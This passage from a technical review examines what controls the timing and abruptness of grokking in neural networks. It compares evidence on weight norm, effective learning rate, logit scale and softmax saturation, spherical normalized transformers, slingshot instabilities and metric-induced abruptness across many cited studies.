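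A longer context delays the onset in this derivation but brings it forward in Aoyama and colleagues' equation. The two results can both be right, because a longer context in ordinary text supplies more tokens per step and more repeated pairs, while in the artificial task it only adds more wrong labels to choose from. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the effects of extra tokens and repeated pairs level off while the search keeps getting harder, and at their longest contexts the onset may have started to come later again.

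### Representations as the nearer cause

Some researchers look for the cause of the onset in the network's internal representations, which both the task and the optimizer affect. Truong and colleagues propose spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the activations vary across directions. It is 1 if they vary equally in every direction and 0 if they vary in only one. If they vary equally in two of four directions and not at all in the other two, it is 0.5.

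In ten runs on addition modulo 97, the entropy started at about 0.78 and fell while the network was still failing on unseen problems. A marked drop preceded generalization in every run, by an average of 1,020 steps. At the moment of generalization, the entropy averaged 0.609 and ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across runs. Truong and colleagues describe 0.609 as a threshold that the entropy crosses before a network generalizes, but since the entropy was falling, the runs above that average must have generalized before crossing it.

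To test whether the fall in entropy matters, they blended each problem's representation with 10% of another problem's during training, which kept the entropy high. The mean onset rose from 14,360 to 19,420 steps. The blending could also have changed the weight norm, so in a control experiment they rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the ordinary runs. In the 28 of 30 control runs that generalized, the mean onset was 22,664 steps.

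This is good evidence that the norm alone doesn't determine the onset. It is weaker evidence for entropy, because blending two problems that usually have different answers also makes the training signal harder to learn from. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects could explain part of the delay.

In the ordinary runs, the weight norm grew and then leveled off before the networks generalized, even though λ was 1. This is also hard to reconcile with the weight-norm view, because the delay law, which comes from the same group, requires the norm to fall.

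Low entropy is not enough for generalization either, because a network can simplify its representations without learning the pattern in the task. In a feed-forward network trained on arithmetic modulo 41, entropy fell to 0.15, but test accuracy and Fourier alignment stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) manipulated a similar quantity, effective dimensionality, in the other direction. A representation has effective dimensionality k if its variance is spread equally over k directions. After each network had trained normally for a while, Kazanskii penalized variance outside a chosen number of leading directions. On addition modulo 97, the mean onset in a feed-forward network fell from 362,100 to 6,900 steps, a 52-fold speedup. In transformers, the speedup was 1.5- to 2-fold.

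The fall in dimensionality came before generalization in every run, often long before. In feed-forward networks without the penalty, the dimensionality of the deepest layer had halved by step 15,000 to 25,000, while generalization came between steps 250,000 and 500,000. With a gap that long, the fall in dimensionality can't be the immediate trigger of generalization.

The penalty may also work by shrinking the network's representations, which lowers the penalty even if their shape doesn't change. A network could do this by reducing the gains of its normalization layers, if these are trainable. That would resemble the scale decay that restored grokking in Lyle and colleagues' transformers, and it would explain why a target of 64 directions worked as well as a target of 16. The comparison with untreated networks somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because those networks used a weight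 decay of only 0.1. By Kataria's formula, raising the weight decay to 1 would by itself cut the time to onset by more than a factor of four.

Whatever the mechanism, the result counts against the strong form of the task-and-data view. Adding the penalty changed the date by a factor of 52, even though the task, data and learning rate stayed the same.

### What these studies held fixed

Supporters of the other two views can correctly reply that most of this evidence comes from experiments that never varied the effective learning rate on its own.

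| Study | Learning rate and weight decay | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| Kataria | Four values of each, in all combinations | Free |
| Aoyama and colleagues | One peak learning rate and one weight decay in their own runs | Free |
| Muşat and colleagues | Learning rate of one in the proof | Free |
| Truong and colleagues | One value of each | Matched to ordinary runs in one experiment |
| Kazanskii | One value of each per network and task | Free |

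The norm-matched experiment is a partial exception. It had the same learning rate and norm as the ordinary runs, and therefore the same ratio η/‖w‖, yet the onset came more than 8,000 steps later. Neither the norm nor the effective learning rate can explain that delay.

In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, the learning rate schedule varied along with the batch and context sizes. Every run trained on a billion tokens and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1% of training. With 16 sequences of 64 tokens, this warmup lasted almost 10,000 steps, and induction heads began to form at about step 20,000. With 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the warmup lasted 19 steps. Some of the delay that the equation predicts for small batches and short contexts may come from the longer warmup.

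Kataria's exponents could even support the effective-learning-rate view. Under AdamW, the equilibrium norm of scale-invariant weights is proportional to √(η/λ), so their effective learning rate is proportional to √(ηλ). If grokking took a fixed amount of effective training time, its onset would scale as η^−0.5 × λ^−0.5. The fitted exponents are −0.50 for η and −0.64 for λ. The match may be a coincidence, because Kataria's networks have no normalization layers, but the fit can't rule out the effective-learning-rate view.

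The optimizer plays a larger role in other experiments. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* trained a grid of 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23 and reports the same 1/(ηλ) scaling as the delay laws of Truong and colleagues. But some combinations of η and λ produced networks that generalized and then forgot, or that never fitted the training data, which could not happen if the optimizer only changed the speed of training.

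Architecture also affects whether and when networks grok. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), two-layer networks grokked in four of five runs on modular arithmetic, plain four-layer networks grokked in none, and eight-layer networks with skip connections and LayerNorm grokked in three. The average delay was 72,000 steps for the two-layer networks and 33,000 for the eight-layer ones.

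The claim that the optimizer only scales the time until behavior changes also implies that doubling the data should shorten that time by the same factor at every learning rate and weight decay. Researchers can check this without controlling the norm. Kataria's runs did not show this pattern. Adding a task term and interactions between the factors raised R² from 0.73 to 0.82, and the interactions of data with both optimizer settings were significant. The signs of the fitted terms imply that learning rate and weight decay matter most when data are scarce, although Kataria's text describes the learning-rate term the opposite way.

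## What happens when norm, learning rate and output scale are varied separately

Ordinary training can't show whether the weight norm or the effective learning rate determines when behavior changes, because weight decay changes both, along with the logit scale (the overall size of the network's raw outputs). In a network without normalization whose outputs are proportional to the size of each of its three weight matrices, shrinking every weight by 10% lowers the norm by 10%. It also cuts the logits by 27%, because each of the three layers multiplies the signal by 0.9. Under Adam, it raises the effective learning rate by 11%, because the steps stay the same length while the weights get smaller. If the network then generalizes sooner, any of the three changes could be the reason.

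### Norm against learning rate

In Truong and colleagues' held-norm experiment, varying the norm moved the onset about 19-fold, while an eightfold change in the learning rate moved it only 1.7- to 3.2-fold. Weight decay can't explain these differences, because it shrinks all the weight matrices by the same fraction and the rescaling after each step undoes that.

The same runs can be used to test whether a higher effective learning rate makes a network generalize sooner. A network held at 1.30 times its natural norm with η = 0.002 generalized later than one held at 0.85 times with η = 0.001, although its effective learning rate was 31% higher. The median onset was 23,168 steps for the high-norm network and 1,492 for the low-norm one. Even with η = 0.008, which made its effective learning rate five times that of the low-norm network, the high-norm network took 11 times as long to generalize.

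So the effective learning rate does not determine when behavior changes in this network. But without normalization, a larger norm also means larger outputs, so the experiment compares the learning rate with the norm and the logit scale together. The result therefore doesn't refute Lyle and colleagues' view for normalized networks.

The large effects also depend on holding the norm fixed. Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, took pairs of partly trained networks, gave one the other's norm, and then let it train freely. Its delay moved only about 30% of the way toward the other network's. Swapping the directions instead changed which solution the network reached. In all 40 recombinations, the final solution resembled the one reached by the network that supplied the direction.

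### How large outputs stall learning

Networks that choose among answers usually train with cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. With two possible answers and logits (m, 0), where the first answer is correct, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Its slope with respect to the correct answer's logit has size e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)).

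| Logits | Probability of the right answer | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| (4, 0) | 98.2% | 0.0181 | 0.0180 |
| (8, 0) | 99.97% | 0.000335 | 0.000335 |
| (16, 0) | 99.99999% | 0.00000011 | 0.00000011 |

The network chooses the same answer in every row, but the gradient shrinks by a factor of about a million, an effect called softmax saturation. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that saturation explains why generalization comes late and why it often never comes without weight decay.

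Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by scaling up all its logits, which Prieto and colleagues call naïve loss minimization. In a network without biases or normalization, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by c^L, where L is the number of layers, so the network can scale up its logits by growing its weights along their current direction. After Prieto and colleagues' networks had fitted their training data, the cosine between the updates to the output layer and this direction reached 0.9. At that value, the part of the update that turns the weights is 44% as long as the whole update.

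Scale-invariant weights cannot lower the loss in this way, because their gradient is always perpendicular to them. Prieto and colleagues made the updates in ordinary networks perpendicular to the weights too, using an optimizer that removes the parallel part of the gradient. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113, without weight decay, reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps and had no initial phase of overfitting.

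Logits can also become too large for the computer's arithmetic. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculate that in standard 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^(−m) rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 16.6. The gradient for the right answer then becomes zero, an error that Prieto and colleagues call softmax collapse. In bf16, a 16-bit format, this happens once m exceeds about 5.5.

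Prieto and colleagues avoided the collapse by replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly. Networks that had stayed at chance without weight decay now grokked, and their weight norm rose substantially as they did. Grokking therefore does not require a falling norm, even on the arithmetic tasks that provide the best evidence for the weight-norm view.

Barron and colleagues kept the usual loss and corrected only the rounding. They trained a network without weight decay or normalization to compute a² + b² modulo 97. With the standard formula, test accuracy rose to 61%, then dropped to 23% when m reached the rounding limit near step 1,250. With the corrected formula, accuracy kept rising smoothly to 85%, so rounding errors caused the drop. Barron and colleagues note that such extreme logits are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

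Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so small gradients don't necessarily lead to small steps. According to Barron and colleagues, Adam's steps stay close to full length until m approaches 18.4 at the usual settings. Large logits must therefore slow grokking by more than just shrinking the gradients, perhaps because more of each update goes into scaling up the logits.

### Changing the logit scale at a fixed norm

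Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the logit scale from the norm by adding a temperature, a fixed number that divides the logits before the loss. The temperature is not a weight, so changing it leaves the norm as it is. Truong used the same kind of two-layer network as in the held-norm experiment, with 12 seeds for each setting, and measured the logit scale after the division as the average length of the vector of logits at onset. For addition modulo 59, the results were:

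| Held norm (natural value = 1) | Temperature | Logit scale at onset | Median onset (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1.00 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.15 | 29.5 | 9,100 |
| 1.15 | 1.30 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.50 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.70 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Raising the norm by 15% delayed onset by 8,925 steps. Interpolating between the rows for temperatures 1.30 and 1.50 gives an estimated onset of about 5,170 steps at the higher norm with the original logit scale of 23.9. Restoring the logit scale therefore removes about 7,430 steps of the delay, or 83%. For addition modulo 97, it removes 89%.

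These percentages seem to slightly overstate the effect of the logit scale. The onset grows exponentially with the held norm, so ratios are a better comparison than differences. On a logarithmic scale, restoring the logit scale recovers about 72% of the delay for modulus 59 and 81% for modulus 97. At equal logit scales, the networks with the larger norm still generalized 41% and 26% later, respectively. A 15% larger norm also lowers the effective learning rate, which would account for a delay of about 15%.

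Raising the temperature from 1.00 to 1.70 increased the time needed to fit the training data only from 175 to 200 steps, so the higher temperature did not simply speed up training in general.

Truong also trained networks at every combination of four norms and three temperatures. The logit scale alone explained 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the onset for both moduli, compared with about 41% for the norm alone. Adding the norm to the logit scale explained only another 1–2%. In two settings with the same logit scale (19.6), a 10% larger norm changed the onset only from 2,125 to 2,475 steps. Truong measured the logit scale at onset, so the correlation could partly reflect how long each network had trained, and the temperature experiment is better evidence that the logit scale causes the delay.

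Squared error penalizes the distance between outputs and targets, so logits that are too large increase the loss. In Truong's experiment, the targets kept the logit scale near 1 for modulus 59, and changing the temperature hardly affected it. A 15% larger norm still delayed the onset 1.7- to 1.9-fold, about half the 3.4-fold delay under cross-entropy. Neither the logit scale nor a 13% lower effective learning rate can explain a delay of that size, so the norm must also affect the onset in some other way.

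Two further results do not fit a pure logit-scale account:

- In a transformer without LayerNorm, raising the norm by 15% delayed the onset from about 1,240 to 16,100 steps, and a temperature of 1.70 brought it back to about 3,460. But the logit scale at onset was lower in the slow runs than in the fast baseline runs, 165 compared with 208. Truong attributes this to erratic logit growth and gives no recovery percentage for the transformer.
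- In the two-layer network, moving norm between the first and last layers changed the onset up to 2.2-fold, although the total norm was constant and the logit scale changed little.

### Rounding errors in the held-norm runs

Truong repeated the runs at high norms in 64-bit arithmetic, which delays softmax collapse until the logits are much larger. At 1.15 times the natural norm, the onset was nearly the same as in 32-bit. At 1.25 times, the 32-bit networks generalized after about 25,400 steps, with 31% of the training examples in softmax collapse, while the 64-bit networks had not generalized after 60,000 steps. Rounding errors can therefore make generalization happen earlier as well as prevent it.

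The earlier held-norm runs at 1.25 and above used nearly the same setup, so they probably contain the same errors. The slower growth of the delay at 1.30 may be an artifact, and the 19-fold figure is not reliable. Between norms of 0.85 and 1.15, where rounding made no difference, changing the norm still changed the onset ninefold at the lowest learning rate, so the norm has a larger effect than the learning rate. The claim that a very high norm only delays grokking needs checking in 64-bit arithmetic.

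### Output scale in other networks

If the logit-scale account is right, networks without weight decay should generalize when something else keeps the logits from growing. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) ran an experiment that tests this in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*. They separated the components of a fast-grokking transformer design from *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) and trained one-layer versions on addition modulo 113 for up to 50,000 steps.

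In these transformers, each logit is the product of four numbers: the length of the network's final internal vector, the length of the output weights for that answer, the cosine of the angle between them, and a fixed multiplier. Hampton and colleagues fixed each length at 1 or left it free, set the multiplier to 1 or 10, and trained with or without weight decay. They ran each of the 16 combinations with ten seeds. Without weight decay, 19 of the 20 runs with both lengths fixed generalized, and none of the other 60 did. Fixing only one length wasn't enough, as the account predicts, because the other could still grow.

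With both lengths fixed, the multiplier sets an upper limit on the logits that the network cannot change. Hampton and colleagues varied the multiplier in such networks, this time with weight decay:

| Multiplier | Runs that generalized | Mean onset (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 1,280 |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 580 |
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 820 |
| 20 | 10 of 10 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 10 of 10 | 5,480 |
| 100 | 9 of 10 | 7,422 |

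The mean onset changed more than ninefold between multipliers of 2 and 50. A multiplier of 1 also worked well, with a mean onset of 660 steps, although it keeps the probability of the right answer below about 6%. With the probability that low, the gradient never becomes negligible, but the network can still be fully accurate because the right answer only needs a higher probability than each of the other 112.

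When the lengths were free and weight decay was on, a larger multiplier had the opposite effect. With normalized output weights, for example, raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 cut the mean onset from 24,680 to 9,420 steps. Singh and colleagues also found that larger multipliers led to earlier generalization when the norm was free. These results needn't conflict with Truong's, because a network with free weights can offset a larger multiplier by using smaller weights, so the multiplier doesn't determine the logit scale. Smaller weights also change direction faster at the same learning rate.

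Researchers can also limit the logits by adding a penalty to the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) reports that, in a simple linear classifier, such a penalty produced grokking in cases where the classifier would otherwise only overfit. The delay before generalization lengthened as the penalty weakened, and grew without bound as the penalty approached zero.

### What LayerNorm changes

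If the norm acts mainly through the size of the outputs, normalization should weaken its effect on timing. Truong and colleagues tested this by training a one-layer attention network with LayerNorm on different shares of the addition table and comparing the norms at onset. The standard deviation of the total norm was 15–17% of its mean, compared with 1–2% in the two-layer network without normalization. Only the output layer had a nearly constant norm at onset, with a standard deviation of 3–5%. This layer comes after the last normalization, so its size directly affects the logits.

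Holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed, including the output layer, at most about doubled the time to onset. We might expect a longer delay for the output layer if the logit scale determines when onset occurs. One possible reason for the smaller effect is that LayerNorm usually has trainable gains, and larger gains before the output layer could make up for smaller output weights.

Without LayerNorm, the steep delay law returned, with its exponent of about 15. The median onset rose from 718 steps at 0.85 times the natural norm to 73,966 steps at 1.15 times. LayerNorm also changes how the network learns in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the logit scale. But it shows that a delay law measured without normalization can't predict timing in a normalized network.

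### Two roles of the weight norm

These results support distinguishing two roles of the weight norm. When no normalization follows the weights, a larger norm makes the network's outputs larger, which can greatly delay generalization under cross-entropy. If normalization directly follows the weights and removes their scale, the norm affects only how fast their direction changes. Lowering the norm then has the same effect as raising the learning rate, and Lyle and colleagues' view applies.

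Many transformers contain both scale-invariant weights and weights whose scale affects the output, so "the weight norm" is ambiguous unless one specifies which weights. The norm of the output layer affects the logit scale. When no normalization follows the query and key matrices, their norm affects how sharp attention is, as in Lyle and colleagues' normalized transformers that failed to generalize.

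None of these experiments varied the norm, learning rate and logit scale independently in a normalized network. Truong and colleagues varied the norm and learning rate, but the logit scale changed with the norm. Truong's temperature experiment and Hampton and colleagues' experiment each used a single learning rate. Lyle and colleagues caused grokking by raising the learning rate, but weight decay could still shrink the gains of the normalization layers.

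The missing experiment needs a network in which every weight matrix before the output layer is exactly scale-invariant. Researchers would keep the gains and the output layer's norm fixed and set the logit scale with a temperature. As a check on the setup, doubling both the norm of the scale-invariant weights and their learning rate should leave an Adam run almost unchanged. Researchers could then vary the learning rate at several temperatures.

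These experiments should also measure how fast the weights rotate, because the learning rate and norm do not always predict it. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong and colleagues found rotations of only 0.01 to 0.02 degrees per step in networks that were grokking. They compare this with the 2.6 degrees given by the equilibrium formula for SGD. The AdamW formula gives about 0.6 degrees, which is still 30 to 60 times too high.

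If grokking takes a fixed amount of effective training time, raising the learning rate eightfold should make it start eight times sooner at every temperature. If it started only two or three times sooner, as it did without normalization, the effective learning rate would affect when grokking starts without fully determining it, even in a normalized network.

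## Whether fixing the norm makes change gradual or only earlier

A network that generalizes sooner may still do so just as abruptly. The main evidence that norm control also makes the change gradual comes from a transformer that keeps its internal vectors on a sphere.

### A transformer on a sphere

In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Alper Yıldırım trained one-layer transformers that keep the vector carried for each token at length 1, rescaling it before each block and again after adding the block's output. The output weights for each answer also have length 1. Each logit is the cosine of the angle between the token's final vector and the answer's weights, multiplied by a fixed temperature of 10 (Truong's experiments divided the logits by the temperature instead), so it can never exceed 10.

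This design normalizes activations, the vectors that pass through the network, but lets the norm of every weight matrix outside the output layer grow or shrink. Doubling the matrix that produces a block's output still has an effect, because the block then contributes more to the running vector before the rescaling. Lyle and colleagues' Normalize-and-Project fixes the norms of the weight matrices, and nGPT, a related design for language models, normalizes both weights and activations.

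Yıldırım trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with ten seeds per setting. Each step used all the training data, so one epoch is one step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, networks with LayerNorm and weight decay soon fitted the training data but generalized only after 54,160 epochs on average. Spherical networks without weight decay took 2,480 epochs, and their training and test accuracy rose together from the start. On multiplication modulo 113, the mean time to generalize fell from 28,220 to 2,200 epochs. The LayerNorm networks in that comparison also had normalized output weights and a fixed temperature, so those two changes alone don't remove the delay.

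Yıldırım argues that ordinary networks memorize partly by using the length of their vectors, which they can't do when the vectors are constrained to a sphere. Yıldırım also links the result to the norm-separation delay law, which predicts no delay if memorizing and generalizing solutions have the same norm. But that law is about the norm of the weights, and the sphere constraint leaves most of the weights free.

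Output scale could explain part of the speedup. Hampton and colleagues compared the sphere with LayerNorm while keeping the output weights normalized and the multiplier at 10, without weight decay. All ten spherical runs generalized and none of the LayerNorm runs did. However, LayerNorm with gains of 1 gives a vector with 128 entries a length of about 11.3, so its logits could reach 113, compared with 10 on the sphere. Large multipliers also delayed generalization in spherical networks, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the sphere from that of smaller logits.

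### Tasks on which the sphere fails

Yıldırım also tested the design on S5, the task of combining two reorderings of five objects, where the result depends on which is applied first. With LayerNorm, eight of ten runs generalized, after 39,900 epochs on average. None of the twenty spherical runs, ten with weight decay and ten without, generalized within 100,000 epochs. All twenty fitted the training data, but their test accuracy stayed near chance.

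Yıldırım suggests that a sphere suits modular addition, which networks solve by placing numbers on circles, but not S5, whose known solutions have a more complicated structure. If so, the sphere should work on other tasks that networks can solve with circles. Hampton and colleagues' results don't fit this prediction well. They tested a version of the design that starts with wave-like token embeddings. All ten runs succeeded on addition modulo 97, but none did on addition modulo 59, which has the same kind of structure. On subtraction modulo 113, only one of ten succeeded.

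The amount of data may matter more than structure for modulus 59, because 30% of that table is only 1,044 problems, compared with 3,831 for modulus 113. Hampton and colleagues did not run ordinary networks on these tasks, but they did compare the two designs at different depths on addition modulo 113. With 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers, none of the spherical networks generalized within 50,000 epochs, while some ordinary ones did.

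### Normalization that leaves the plateau in place

The sphere normalizes at every point in the network, but more normalization does not always make networks generalize sooner. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, networks generalized earliest with LayerNorm only before the feed-forward block, and later when it was also placed before attention. LayerNorm only before attention helped only slightly. RMSNorm gave very similar results.

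They also tested whether networks use vector length to memorize. At each step of training a network without LayerNorm, they measured what the training loss would be if the input to the feed-forward block had length 1. This loss was much higher than the actual training loss while the network was memorizing, and the gap shrank as the network generalized. This supports Yıldırım's premise, at least for the feed-forward block.

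The spherical network also normalizes the inputs to the queries and keys, which on its own prevented generalization in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The length of the vectors may explain the difference. With the same weights, inputs of length 1 produce attention scores 128 times smaller than inputs of length 11.3, so attention starts almost evenly spread.

Uniform attention can remove the delay by itself. When Yıldırım gave each of the three tokens a fixed one-third share of attention, networks with LayerNorm generalized in all ten runs on addition, and their training and test accuracy rose together. Some of the sphere's effect could therefore come from more uniform attention.

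A plateau can also persist in a thoroughly normalized network. In *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, Li (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with RMSNorm and normalized queries and keys on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. With ordinary weight decay, test accuracy was still below 50% after 3,000 steps.

Li attributes this to scale invariance. Once the network fits its training data, the gradients nearly vanish, and weight decay shrinks the weights without changing their direction. Li's alternative subtracts the same amount from every singular value of a matrix. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 5 and 0.5. Shrinking it by 10% gives 4.5 and 0.45, which leaves the matrix's direction unchanged. Subtracting 0.5 from each value instead gives 4.5 and 0, which removes the second singular direction. With this method, test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000 steps.

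The explanation is probably too strong. Shrinking scale-invariant weights raises their effective learning rate, so even small gradients can eventually change their direction. Li also tested only one task and reported no results across seeds. Still, the experiment shows that normalized activations don't guarantee a quick or gradual change.

### Spread compared with the length of the wait

The spherical networks' onset of generalization varied by many fewer epochs between seeds, but it also came much sooner. The last column divides the standard deviation by the mean, using the figures in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*.

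| Task and learning rate | Network | Mean onset (epochs) | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 0.0001 | LayerNorm | 54,160 | 13,490 | 25% |
| Addition, 0.0001 | Sphere, no weight decay | 2,480 | 464 | 19% |
| Addition, 0.0001 | Sphere, weight decay | 2,400 | 353 | 15% |
| Addition, 0.0006 | LayerNorm | 7,800 | 1,095 | 14% |
| Addition, 0.0006 | Sphere, no weight decay | 820 | 199 | 24% |
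| Addition, 0.0006 | Sphere, weight decay | 1,560 | 853 | 55% |
| Multiplication | LayerNorm | 28,220 | 3,676 | 13% |
| Multiplication | Sphere, no weight decay | 2,200 | 253 | 12% |

At the lower learning rate, the sphere without weight decay reduced the mean onset 22-fold. Making every run 22 times faster would have cut the standard deviation from 13,490 to about 620 epochs. It fell to 464, so most of the reduction comes from the speedup. Relative to the mean, the standard deviation fell from 25% to 19%, but with only ten runs per setting, that difference could easily be due to chance.

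The relative spread increased at the higher learning rate. The increase from 14% to 24% could be chance, but 55% is too large for that. Yıldırım suggests that weight decay keeps shrinking weights whose size no longer matters, which raises the effective learning rate until training becomes unstable. This explanation can apply only to the scale-invariant parts of the network, such as the output weights.

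Hampton and colleagues found the opposite effect of weight decay, apparently at the same settings. Their spherical networks generalized after 820 epochs on average with weight decay and 1,240 without it, with relative spreads of 21% and 29%. The two studies may have used different accuracy thresholds for addition, but the 55% figure needs replication.

The other comparisons also show no consistent effect on predictability. In three pairs of one-layer settings in which all runs generalized, adding the sphere changed the relative spread from 33% to 11%, from 37% to 29%, and from 18% to 21%. In two-layer networks trained on five data splits, the relative spread was 29% for the ordinary design and 59% for the full spherical design. The sphere would help someone who needs to know the onset to within a few hundred steps, but not to within 10% of the wait.

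### Plateau and transition width

Removing the plateau can make a network improve earlier without making the transition more gradual. Suppose one network stays at chance for 50,000 steps and then takes 3,000 steps to reach full accuracy. Another starts improving immediately and reaches full accuracy after 2,000 steps. The second network has no plateau, but its transition is shorter.

Yıldırım's spherical networks reached full accuracy after an average of 2,480 epochs at the lower learning rate and 820 at the higher one, so their transitions can't have lasted longer than that on average. Measured in steps, the sphere made the change more gradual only if the ordinary networks' transitions were shorter, and Yıldırım doesn't report how long those lasted. The result does show that improvement took up most of the time before the onset.

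No one seems to have published transition widths for networks with normalized activations or fixed weight norms. Miller and colleagues' method could supply them. They fit the accuracy curve with

a·erf(s(t − t*)) + b,

where erf is a standard S-shaped function, t* is the time of the midpoint, s is the sharpness, and a and b set the height of the curve. If accuracy rises from 0% to 100%, it takes 1.81/s steps to go from 10% to 90%. A sharpness of 0.001 per step would give a width of about 1,800 steps.

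In their experiments, the jump was softer when the delay was longer. If norm control followed the same pattern, it would make the jump sharper as well as earlier. But the researchers lengthened the delay by adding irrelevant random bits to their small network's input, not by changing its normalization, so a method that shortens the delay in another way may not sharpen the jump.

Measuring the width of the transition would also require frequent testing. Hampton and colleagues checked accuracy every 200 epochs, so a network that generalized at epoch 820 would have only about four earlier measurements. Accuracy may also understate how long the internal change lasts. Hampton and colleagues cite *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) for evidence that representations keep changing after a network has generalized.

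A steep curve is also not enough to show that grokking is a phase transition like the freezing of water. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a measurable quantity that is connected to the mechanism and changes more sharply as networks or datasets grow. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) proposes a test of this kind that compares networks of different sizes and checks whether a smooth change could explain the results. Running this test with and without norm control would show whether the control changes the type of transition or only its speed.

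### Slingshots

Norm control might also make training steadier. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle in networks trained with Adam long after they have fitted their data. The last layer's weights grow quickly while the network's features hardly change. Then the loss spikes, the features change rapidly, and the weight norm levels off until the next cycle. Test accuracy often jumps at the same time.

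Thilak and colleagues trained networks without explicit regularization and saw grokking almost exclusively at the onset of these slingshots. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant, ε. Raising ε to 0.00001 eliminated the slingshots, and the network still hadn't generalized after 500,000 steps. An instability in the optimizer therefore seemed to determine when these networks generalized.

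Barron and colleagues trace the spikes to softmax collapse. While rounding keeps the gradient for the right answer at zero, Adam's estimate of that gradient's recent size gradually shrinks. When the gradient returns, Adam divides it by a very small number and takes a large step. Their corrected loss removed the spikes, and *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that calculating the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic is enough to remove them. Where weight decay already controlled the norm, Barron and colleagues found that slingshots only slowed and hurt grokking.

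This rounding error can't occur in the spherical network. The loss depends on m, the logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the total probability of the others. With 113 answers and logits between −10 and 10, m can't exceed 15.3, which is below the 32-bit rounding limit of about 16.6. Yıldırım indeed saw large swings in test accuracy with LayerNorm and RMSNorm but a smooth rise in the spherical networks.

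Limiting the logits doesn't always make training stable. Thilak and colleagues normalized the weights and inputs of the last layer and divided the logits by a temperature. At a temperature of 0.25, which limits the logits to 4, training was stable on division and multiplication but became unstable very late on subtraction. Training on division was unstable at the low end of their temperature range, which went down to 0.1, where the limit is 10, as in Yıldırım's design. Rounding to zero can't explain that instability. Even in the stable division runs, test accuracy improved only late in training, so steadier training did not remove the delay.

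Ordinary normalization layers don't prevent slingshots either. Thilak and colleagues observed them in an image network with BatchNorm, and Singh and colleagues observed them in some of their transformers with LayerNorm.

Hampton and colleagues continued training after the onset to see whether networks kept their new ability. Of 25 ordinary two-layer networks, 22 later fell to 95% test accuracy or below at least once, compared with 7 of 25 spherical ones. But 23 of the ordinary networks were above 95% at epoch 50,000, compared with only 20 of the spherical ones. In most of the ordinary networks that relapsed, training accuracy also fell to 95% or below at some point. In six of the seven spherical networks that relapsed, it never fell that low, so the relapse did not show up in training accuracy.

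### Abruptness that comes from the metric

A change can also look abrupt because of how researchers score it. According to Truong and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that emergent abilities are partly an artifact of discontinuous metrics. Schaeffer's argument was about abilities that appear as models get larger, but it applies equally to abilities that appear during training.

Suppose a model has to produce a ten-token answer, and an exact-match test gives credit only if all ten tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it passes with probability p¹⁰. In this example, p rises steadily from 50% to 100% over 10,000 steps.

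| Step | Per-token accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 4,000 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 6,000 | 80% | 11% |
| 8,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 9,000 | 95% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Exact match stays below 3% for the first 4,000 steps and gains 65 percentage points in the last 2,000. Someone who saw only this score might conclude that the model suddenly acquired the ability, although it had been improving at a constant rate.

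This can't be the whole explanation for grokking, because answers in modular arithmetic are a single token, so errors can't compound. Smoother measures also change abruptly. In Thilak and colleagues' division run, the loss on unseen problems first fell, then rose, and much later dropped rapidly to zero. In the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, the probability of a single correct item jumped between saved copies.

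However, single-token accuracy has its own threshold, because the right answer has to become more probable than every other answer. With 113 possible answers, a rise in its probability from 0.8% to 1% can be enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends measuring the network's internal structure. If only test accuracy changes, the jump may be a property of the benchmark, but if an internal measure changes first, there is better reason to think the network itself has changed. Hidden progress measures do change first in grokking, but often much more gradually than accuracy, so the scoring may account for some of the steepness.

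For many tasks, exact match is still the score that matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a steep rise in exact match can reflect a real change in what a model is useful for.

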